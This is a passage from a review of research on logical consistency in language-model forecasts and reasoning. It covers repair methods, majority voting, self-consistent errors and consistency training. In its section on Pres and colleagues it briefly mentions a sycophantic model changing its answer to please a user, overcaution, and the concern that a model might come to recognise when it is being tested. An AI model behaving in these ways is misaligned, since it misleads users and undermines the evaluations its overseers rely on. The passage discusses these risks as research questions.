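The paper's summary mentions correlations above 0.9 for "some" checks, but only one of the 40 correlations it reports (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures) is that high, at 0.92. The estimates are rough because they come from only 12 to 14 forecasters. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.49. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, since several forecasters share a model and differ only in the prompt.

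The conditional check may be the most informative because it is hard to pass by hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Some of the correlation must come from general ability. Paleka and colleagues found that the Brier scores also correlated with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The combined arbitrage score's correlations with the Brier scores were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, although those of the frequentist measure reached 0.85 and 0.66.

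### Enforcing consistency

The researchers built ArbitrageForecaster to test whether consistency itself improves accuracy. It repairs a model's forecasts much as a solver repairs answers on logic datasets. It starts with a question, writes the related questions for a chosen check, and prompts the model for a forecast on each. It then finds the consistent prices that the trader would choose and returns the new price for the original question as its forecast.

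One round of the procedure does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. One round moves the first forecast to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, so they still disagree. The researchers therefore applied the procedure up to four times. With all ten checks, four nested rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only three checks.

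The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions after four rounds. The middle columns give the average guaranteed profit, and lower values are better in every column.

| Check enforced | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
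| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each version improved on the check it enforced. Enforcing the negation check cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts about 9% less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing one check does not reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks.

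The last row is more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. Enforcing expected evidence reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by 6%. But the share of negation pairs that failed rose from 43% to 53%, and the tables give no margins of error. The procedure also used 12 extra forecasts per question. Averaging that many forecasts might have helped just as much without enforcing consistency, and the study didn't compare the procedure with a method that used the same amount of computation.

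The trader's guaranteed profit does not mean the forecast becomes more accurate, because the profit comes from the whole group of questions, while the Brier score covers only the original one. In the example with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the repair lowers the first forecast to 0.45. If the event happens, that forecast is worse than before, and only the forecast on the negated question improves.

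Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that a method that improved consistency on one check did not appear to help on others. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs. But large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and large violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Both increases could be due to chance, since there were only 104 paraphrase questions and 51 tests of Bayes' rule, but neither check showed any sign of a benefit.

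### Why the correlation and the experiment disagree

The correlation comes from comparing models that differ in size, training data and reasoning skill as well as in consistency. A model that has a lot of information about an election will tend to forecast it well, and its forecasts for related questions will tend to be consistent because they draw on the same information. Differences in information between models can therefore produce the correlation even if consistency has no effect on accuracy.

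ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a single model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The only new information it uses about an event comes from the model's other forecasts. Making forecasts more consistent can also make them less accurate. For example, replacing every forecast with 50% would remove all negation violations but worsen GPT-4o-mini's Brier score from 0.185 to 0.25.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy is still useful for choosing between forecasters before the outcomes are known, if nobody has tuned them to pass the checks. When a developer optimises the consistency score, the score can improve without any gain in accuracy, as happened when ArbitrageForecaster enforced negation.

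### Newer models and other questions

The correlation also appears in newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous 60 days of returns for a share and asked about the next day's return. Fourteen questions covered every combination of four ranges, so the researchers knew all the logical relations and did not need a language model to write the questions. They measured inconsistency by the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts, which ranged from 0.002 to 0.199. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but their rank correlation with inconsistency was 0.91.

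The results call for caution because some of the models' training data extended past the dates in the test, and a model that had memorised the returns would be both accurate and consistent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* discusses such leakage as a general problem with testing on past events.

Andrews and Sarkar also tried putting all 14 questions in one query. With GPT-OSS-120B, one of the most consistent models, this removed nearly all the inconsistency. They report the effect on consistency but not on accuracy.

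In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news stories. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, not consistency, but the model's long-range forecasts also became more consistent. This is what we would expect if better forecasting produces consistency. Despite the paper's title, the questions have short answers, usually one to three words, such as the name of a person or place.

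### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the negative result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, where they improved both consistency and accuracy. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about six related questions on average, and GPT-5.1 forecast those too. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revise them. Training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts about equally.

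On 1,587 questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations of the three kinds of rule used in training fell by 82–90%. The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. The last column covers sets of forecasts that should add up to 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
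|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

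The two methods that removed all inconsistency were among the least accurate, and one was worse than doing nothing. Removing the consistency penalty did not significantly change the model's accuracy (p = 0.70). This comparison does not fully isolate the penalty's effect, because removing it also doubled the weight on accuracy during training. Still, these results provide no evidence that the penalty made the forecasts more accurate. Most of the gain depended on access to the reasoning, which let the model judge which forecasts had better evidence.

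Yuan and colleagues give an example of why logic cannot settle this. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is inconsistent. The smallest repair sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. Because the true chances are always consistent, this kind of repair can never increase the total squared error across the related questions, but it can increase the error on the question someone actually asked.

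Taking the simple average of ten forecasts improved the Brier score by 6.6% without using any logical relations, about as much as ArbitrageForecaster improved it by enforcing expected evidence. The models and questions were different, but extra forecasts alone could plausibly explain ArbitrageForecaster's best result.

Yuan and colleagues showed that training can make forecasts much more consistent without a detectable loss of accuracy, which is useful to anyone whose plans depend on several related forecasts. They measured consistency only on the kinds of rules used in training, so their experiment does not show whether the improvement would extend to others, such as the conditional check. They also scored only the final probabilities, not the written arguments, which someone asking for advice about a footbridge would also need.

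## Choosing the most common of several answers

Repeated forecasts can be combined by averaging them, and other kinds of answer can be combined by majority voting, which chooses the most common one. Majority voting needs no training, but a program must be able to count how often each answer occurs, and the method helps only if the model's most common answers tend to be right.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

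With enough samples, voting returns the answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over seven values. In 40 attempts, the right answer will get about 12 votes and each wrong answer about four, so the vote will usually be right. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will get about 20 votes, and the vote will usually be wrong.

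*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early experiment in which choosing the most common of 40 sampled answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The guide adds that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples. That holds only for questions where the model's most likely answer is correct.

On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, 64 times each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger than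 the losses. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points, but it can raise accuracy by up to 55 points on a question the model gets right 45% of the time.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano. On a group of GPQA questions that the model got right only about 13% of the time, voting lowered its accuracy to about 4%. This drop follows almost directly from arithmetic, because if the right option out of four gets 13% of the answers, some wrong option must get at least 29%. Bahuguna's finding that such questions can make up more than half of a hard test is more useful.

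Voting also can't remove an error that affects every sample in the same way. Byerly (2024) found in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* that, on questions about long documents, voting amplified errors caused by the position of information. This matters for open-ended work, which often starts with a long document such as an inspection report.

### Answers that a program cannot count

If three of five answers are "A" and two are "B", then "A" is the most common answer. But if a model writes ten reports on a footbridge, all ten texts will be different, and each will get one vote. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) notes that a majority can no longer be counted directly once the number of possible outputs is unlimited.

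One workaround is to extract a short verdict from each report, such as the greatest risk, and vote on that. Floods might win with six votes out of ten, but the engineer needs a report, and the six reports that name floods may recommend different repairs. Three methods try to apply voting to the whole text. All three have "self-consistency" in their names, which here refers to voting.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced universal self-consistency, in which the model itself identifies the most common answer. The model writes several responses, usually eight. The software puts them all into one prompt, asks the same model which is most consistent with the rest, and returns that response unchanged. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a model can judge whether texts agree more easily than whether they are correct.

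*Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces fine-grained self-consistency, in which the model reads five responses and writes a new one from the parts that most of them share, instead of selecting one. Two optional steps reduce noise and computation. One discards the responses that share the least wording with the others, and the other keeps only one response from each group of similar ones. Combining responses can preserve a good passage from one that is weak overall. When the responses give advice, though, it could also join parts that don't belong together, such as a diagnosis of flood damage from most of the reports and a cheap weld repair that most of them mention in passing.

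Latent self-consistency is the newest of the three. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, designed it to avoid a second reading of all the responses. It works as follows:

1. The model writes ten responses.
2. The software adds six special tokens to the end of each response. The model processes only these tokens, reusing its stored calculations for the rest, and the result is a list of numbers that summarises the response.
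3. The software measures how similar each summary is to the others, giving extra weight to close matches so that a few odd responses have little influence.
4. It returns the response with the highest total.

The special tokens need training before use. Oh and Lee trained them on groups of responses to the same question, so that responses got similar summaries if their final answers matched and dissimilar ones otherwise. The training did not change the language model itself.

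### Results on short answers

Oh and Lee found that ordinary voting does well on short answers but cannot handle long ones, while the earlier free-text methods handle long answers but lose accuracy on short ones. They also found it hard to predict from a question which kind of answer a model would give, so a system cannot easily switch between methods.

The table shows accuracy in percent on short-answer tasks. MATH is a set of competition problems, and the last two rows show averages over six sets covering mathematics, factual knowledge and common sense. The figures come from three papers that used different numbers of samples, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

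| Model and test | One answer | Majority voting | Universal | Fine-grained | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | – | – |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 35.0 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 39.5 | – |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 87.5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 91.3 | – |
| GPT-4, MATH | 50.2 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 56.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six sets | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | – | 72.3 |
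| Llama-3.3-70B, six sets | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | – | 82.6 |

The trade-off is mainly a problem for weaker models. Universal self-consistency scored 4.5 points lower than ordinary voting with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.2 points lower with the 70-billion-parameter model. It also works less well with large numbers of responses. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues went from eight samples to 16, and its choice matched the true majority less often. Latent self-consistency scored within 0.3 points of ordinary voting for every model and added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7–18% for universal self-consistency.

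With GPT-4, fine-grained self-consistency did better than voting, but agreement may not be the reason. When only one of the five programs GPT-4 wrote was correct, the merged program was correct 29.1% of the time, while picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time. In a few cases the merged program was correct when all five were wrong, which is impossible with a vote. The merging step is effectively a sixth attempt at the problem, made with the first five available, and the experiment had no control in which the model got the same five programs and simply tried again.

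### Results on longer text

The gains were smaller and less regular on longer text. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score here is the share of answers that a judge considers true. The score for summaries is the percentage overlap in single words with a human-written summary. The score for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, is the share of programs that pass tests.

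| Test and model | One answer | Universal | Fine-grained | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.9 | 67.7 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 | 44.2 | – | 43.5 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 48.0 | 50.6 | – | 48.8 |
| News summaries, GPT-4 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 38.1 | – |
| News summaries, Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4 | 25.4 | – | 25.4 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 87.1 | – |
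| HumanEval, Llama-3.3-70B | 82.3 | 79.9 | – | 82.3 |

It isn't clear that agreement among the answers produced even these gains. Oh and Lee used GPT-4.1 to identify the most common of the ten answers and checked how often each method picked it. On TruthfulQA with the 70-billion-parameter model, latent self-consistency picked it 94.1% of the time and universal self-consistency only 86.5%, yet universal self-consistency gave more true answers. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to biases in the other methods' selection rules, which apparently helped more than picking the most common answer did. Chen and colleagues found something similar with summaries of government reports. Asking for the most consistent summary raised word overlap from 38.5 to 40.2, while asking for the most detailed one raised it to 42.4.

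Results for ModeX raise the same doubt. ModeX groups responses by the words and phrases they share and returns the most central response in the largest group. With 16 samples, it increased a Qwen model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 71.0% to 78.0%. Choosing the response that the model had given the highest average probability, without comparing responses, also gave 78.0%.

The tasks in these tests are also not fully open-ended. Programs have tests to pass, summaries have a reference text, and most TruthfulQA answers are a sentence or two. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, November 2026) reports a more direct experiment. Three small models each gave 64 answers to each of 120 open-ended prompts, 80 factual questions with answers in prose, and 50 mathematics problems. The software used an embedding model to group the answers by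 meaning, then returned the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it grouped only the final answers.

In mathematics, voting raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points, depending on the model. In a larger test with 200 problems and one model, Qwen2.5-3B, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points, from 59% to 67.5%. On the open-ended prompts, the largest gain was 0.30 points on a judge's ten-point scale, and on the factual questions voting produced no detectable gain. The contrast is a little smaller when each gain is compared with the room left for improvement, although a judge's points and percentages of correct answers are not really comparable. Qwen's open-ended answers already scored about 7.7 out of 10, so its gain of 0.24 with 64 samples was about a tenth of the room left, compared with about a fifth on the 200 mathematics problems.

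Ahmed and Elafifi's explanation is that the answers hardly differed. On a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of Qwen's answers fell into one group. Its 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" all opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. Before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the model's answers were more varied, with only 38% in the largest group, but much worse. Raising the tuned model's temperature to 1.5 also made its answers more varied, but it lowered their average score by 0.81 points, far more than voting recovered.

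The 97% probably overstates how alike the answers were, because embedding models can miss a changed fact, as Hoche and colleagues found. The software might group two answers about the horse that have the same layout but give opposite advice. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge this. They also tested only models with two to three billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the test with a leading model on problems that need long reasoning.

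Even if the samples did vary, the most common answer to an open-ended question may not be the best. If six reports recommend protecting the foundations and four recommend closing the bridge, a majority vote returns only the first recommendation, and the engineer never learns about the second. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that this will usually happen when reasonable people disagree. For such questions, it would be more useful to show the engineer both recommendations and how often each came up.

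### How much agreement reveals

Many systems treat agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. For example, a system accepts an answer if all eight runs give it, and otherwise escalates the question. On average this works fairly well. In Althoubi's experiments with eight open-weight models, agreement separated right from wrong answers to competition mathematics problems with an AUROC above 0.9 for the Qwen3 models (0.5 is chance).

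Choosing the most common answer works much less well on hard questions. Bahuguna looked at the GPQA questions on which each model's answers agreed most. Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5% of them, which is better than its overall accuracy but too low to rely on. Llama's was right on 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least. Using agreement to decide which questions to vote on gave almost exactly the same accuracy as voting on all of them.

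Lucky guesses are part of the problem. Althoubi points out that no signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which limits how well any signal can do on a multiple-choice test. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond, he estimates that 53% of the correct answers were guesses and that the highest possible AUROC was 0.735. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.605. Free-text answers leave less room for lucky guesses, so these low figures may not apply to them.

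### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Voting depends on wrong answers differing from one another. Althoubi tested whether they still do when a model reasons at length before answering. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so he compared the same model in both modes. He did this for two sizes, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and added four models from other families. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

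To measure scatter, he defined a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. Suppose six of a model's eight answers are wrong, and four of those say 12 while two say 15. The index is

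$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 2 \times 1}{6 \times 5} = \frac{14}{30} \approx 0.47.$$

The value would be 1 if all six wrong answers were identical and 0 if they were all different. In this example, the right answer would get two votes and lose to 12, which would get four. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the right answer would have won with its two votes.

Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by between 0.035 and 0.431. On MATH-500, the smaller model's average index rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of different answers it gave across the whole set fell from 522 to 339. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is that the index rose in every comparison. The ten comparisons are not independent experiments, though, because they use only two models.

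The comparison could have been biased because a reasoning model makes fewer errors, so its index comes from a smaller, harder set of problems, which might have more tempting wrong answers. To check this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on only the problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but in the other nine the index was still higher with reasoning on.

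Reasoning appeared to make voting less likely to find the right answer on problems where fewer than half of a model's samples were right (p = 0.10), but it also made such problems much less common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, they made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. These are the problems where voting is at risk, because when most samples are right, the vote almost never goes wrong, however the errors are distributed.

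The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Going from one answer to a vote over eight added 1.1 points on average for the four configurations with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without, which looks like a threefold advantage for the latter. But the reasoning models were already close to 100%. The fairer measure is the share of the available headroom that voting captured:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with eight samples} - \text{accuracy with one}}{1 - \text{accuracy with one}}$$

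By this measure, the reasoning and non-reasoning models achieved nearly the same share of the possible gain, 25.0% and 24.9%. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models achieved a larger share, 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

In the same data, Qwen3-8B gained more accuracy from reasoning for longer than from voting, and used fewer tokens. Without reasoning, it got 84.4% of the MATH-500 problems right with one answer and 89.4% with a vote over eight. With reasoning on, it got 94.8% right with one answer, which took about 4.4 times as many tokens as one answer without reasoning, compared with about eight times as many for the vote.

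Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in. He tested seven weighting schemes, based on signals such as the probability of the answer's tokens or the length of the reasoning, with eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 tests. No scheme beat plain voting in any test after correction for multiple comparisons. Before correction, five tests had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer's tokens was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. These results cover only weighting with eight samples, and a method that discards doubtful answers before the vote might do better.

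All five benchmarks have answer keys, including the mathematics sets that Althoubi calls "open-ended". It seems plausible that long reasoning would also make a model's mistaken advice about a footbridge more uniform, but this is an inference from problems that have answer keys. Researchers testing it would need experts to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong, and would need a reliable way to decide when two wrong pieces of advice are the same.

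### Errors that appear in every sample

The extreme case is an error that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in answers to trivia and science questions. For each question a model had got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may be impossible to correct by voting or to detect by checking whether sampled answers disagree.

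Semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread, separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC fell to 0.46, as expected of a measure that relies on answers varying. The AUROC of a classifier trained on the model's internal states also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. This second drop is more informative because it shows that self-consistent errors are harder to tell from right answers even from inside the model.

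A different model may not share the errors that one model keeps repeating. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6%. That figure leaves out any errors Llama made only part of the time. Still, when Tan and colleagues gave the classifier the internal states of a second model as it read the answer, the classifier's score rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Taking eight samples from each of two unrelated models will probably reveal more errors than taking 16 from one. Using a second model would probably also help researchers who train a model on its own majority answers, since any error that wins the vote becomes part of the training data.

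### Models that approve their own answers

Some systems have a model check its own answer instead of sampling several. This relies on the related assumption that a model's approval of its own work is a sign of quality. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. They asked a model to produce something with a stated property and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered the new question. The score was the rate of agreement between the two steps, adjusted so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

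They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after controlling for their accuracy on a standard medical exam. The regression coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a score 0.1 higher went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

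The link between consistency and mistakes was not detectable when the analysis compared each model only with itself. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model was not detectably more prone to mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. If consistency caused mistakes, we would expect to see some sign of it there. The link between models rests on just ten of them, which differ in many other ways. It also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests, in which a model judges an answer that it has deliberately supported with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would score as consistent on most of these tests, and might also overlook a missing safety warning in its own medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate that tendency from real consistency. Their results are a good reason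 not to choose between two models based on how consistent each one is, but they don't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

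## Training for consistency or logic and testing on open-ended tasks

Voting and repair leave the model unchanged, so they have to run again for every new question. Training could do more if it made a model consistent and the model stayed consistent on open-ended tasks. Researchers have so far tested only parts of this idea. Some have trained models on logic and measured their reasoning on other tasks, some have rewarded models for giving answers that agree with one another, and some have looked for side effects of the training.

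### The case for a general habit

The usual training objective scores each answer separately. Pres and colleagues propose adding a score for groups of answers to related questions. In one version, training would maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n,\; y_1, \dots, y_n)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the usual objective, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are related questions, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the model's answers. The function $\phi$ returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. $\mathbb{E}$ averages $\phi$ over the model's sampled answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency term.

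Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a footbridge is safe, once neutrally and once after saying that it looks safe to her. If the two answers agree 70% of the time, the average of $\phi$ is −0.3. A model that changes its answer to please the user is sycophantic, and training could raise the average to 0 by teaching it to ignore the remark. But the average would also be 0 if the model said every bridge was safe. Pres and colleagues keep the usual objective in the sum to rule out such trivial solutions.

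One of several objections they discuss is that the method only replaces one hard task with another, because someone now has to specify how the answers should be related. They reply that language models can do the checking, since checking whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing consistent answers. That is plausible for short answers, but the paper's rule for facts shows how easily a specification can be wrong. It requires opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. "The bridge is wooden" and "The bridge is steel" contradict each other, yet a model should reject both if the bridge is concrete.

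Another objection is that a model could avoid contradiction by becoming overcautious. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues suggest also rewarding helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They accept that consistency might also make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context, and call this an open empirical question. They argue that for high-stakes uses, a model that explains its behaviour consistently could be worth some loss of accuracy.

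A further reason for doubt is that larger general-purpose models have often outperformed neural networks with known structure built into their design. Pres and colleagues answer that their method constrains a model's behaviour without changing its design. They also discuss the safety concern that pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself and recognise when someone is testing it. They think a model trained to describe itself accurately would be easier to oversee, but they still recommend testing for deception.

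All these replies are arguments, since the paper reports no experiments. The hope that consistency will spread rests on the comparison with instruction training, but supervised instruction training shows a model good responses, whereas $\phi$ only measures whether responses fit together. The results on structured data are not encouraging either. LoCo-LMs trained on implication failed at negation, and enforcing the negation rule on forecasts with ArbitrageForecaster made violations of another rule worse. Training on a wide range of relations at once might work better, but those experiments covered only a few.

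### Training on logic and puzzles

If practice with strict rules improves reasoning in general, training on logic problems should help with other subjects. Maniparambil and colleagues' puzzle-trained model improved on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 hard competition math problems. Before training, the model solved 16% of the problems in at least one of 32 attempts. Training it to imitate a stronger model's correct puzzle solutions raised this to 23%. Reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised it to 29%, or to 36% when the researchers added a bonus for correct solutions with unusual reasoning.

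To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a classifier to label each passage of reasoning, for example as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Reinforcement learning without the bonus produced longer runs of calculating and checking on the mathematics problems, but it made hypotheses 70% rarer and backtracking 80% rarer. Adding the bonus preserved much of the hypothesizing and backtracking.

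The best result therefore came from rewarding variety, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding consistency. But the measure favours variety because it requires only one success in 32 attempts, and the bonus helped much less when the model had a single attempt. The last increase, from 29% to 36%, is a difference of only seven problems and could be partly luck.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pre-trained, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects at a time and tested it on all four. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The table shows gains in percentage points.

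| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training helped with mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but training on other subjects barely improved performance on logic and puzzles. Even logic training raised the score on other puzzles by only 3.4 points. These results count somewhat against the idea of a general logical skill, since the two kinds of puzzle seem much closer to each other than either is to mathematics.

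The gains in mathematics may not reflect better reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned much of its mathematics in pre-training and that further training on any subject activates it. In the logic run, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.4% at the first training step to 60.6% at the end, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model on the same test before any further training. Because the two test setups gave such different starting scores, some of the gain probably came from adapting to the prompt or the scoring.

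*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separated three kinds of reasoning. Deduction problems asked a model to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Induction problems asked for the next number in a sequence. Abduction problems asked it to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would explain it. The researchers trained two models with about eight billion parameters on solutions that two larger models wrote for about 16,000 of these problems.

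The researchers then tested the smaller models on five sets of problems in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain was 14.6 points, and training on deduction gave the best averages. But the largest gain partly reflects luck, because the researchers trained 64 versions of the models. Fifty of these versions improved at choosing the most likely explanation of an event, but only 18 improved at judging explanations of who or what a pronoun refers to.

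The gains also didn't depend on the model learning the skill a task requires. Detective puzzles mostly require abduction, but training on deduction helped with them more than training on abduction did. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a Llama model's solutions, its scores on the symbolic problems fell in 43 of 48 comparisons, but this training also produced its best average on the ordinary-language tasks. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the style of the solutions rather than their logic.

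None of these three studies used an open-ended test. The mathematics problems have a single correct answer, GPQA is multiple-choice, and the five ordinary-language tasks require a choice from a list or a fixed label. The detective puzzles come closest because the model must weigh evidence in a story, but it only has to pick one of the listed answers. Someone giving advice about a footbridge would also have to think of the possible causes.

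### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues did include open-ended tasks. They compared two kinds of reward used in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifiable reward comes from a program or small model that compares the final answer with a reference, typically giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The other kind comes from a reward model, which is a language model trained on human preferences between responses. It scores the whole response and needs no reference answer, so it also works on requests for advice.

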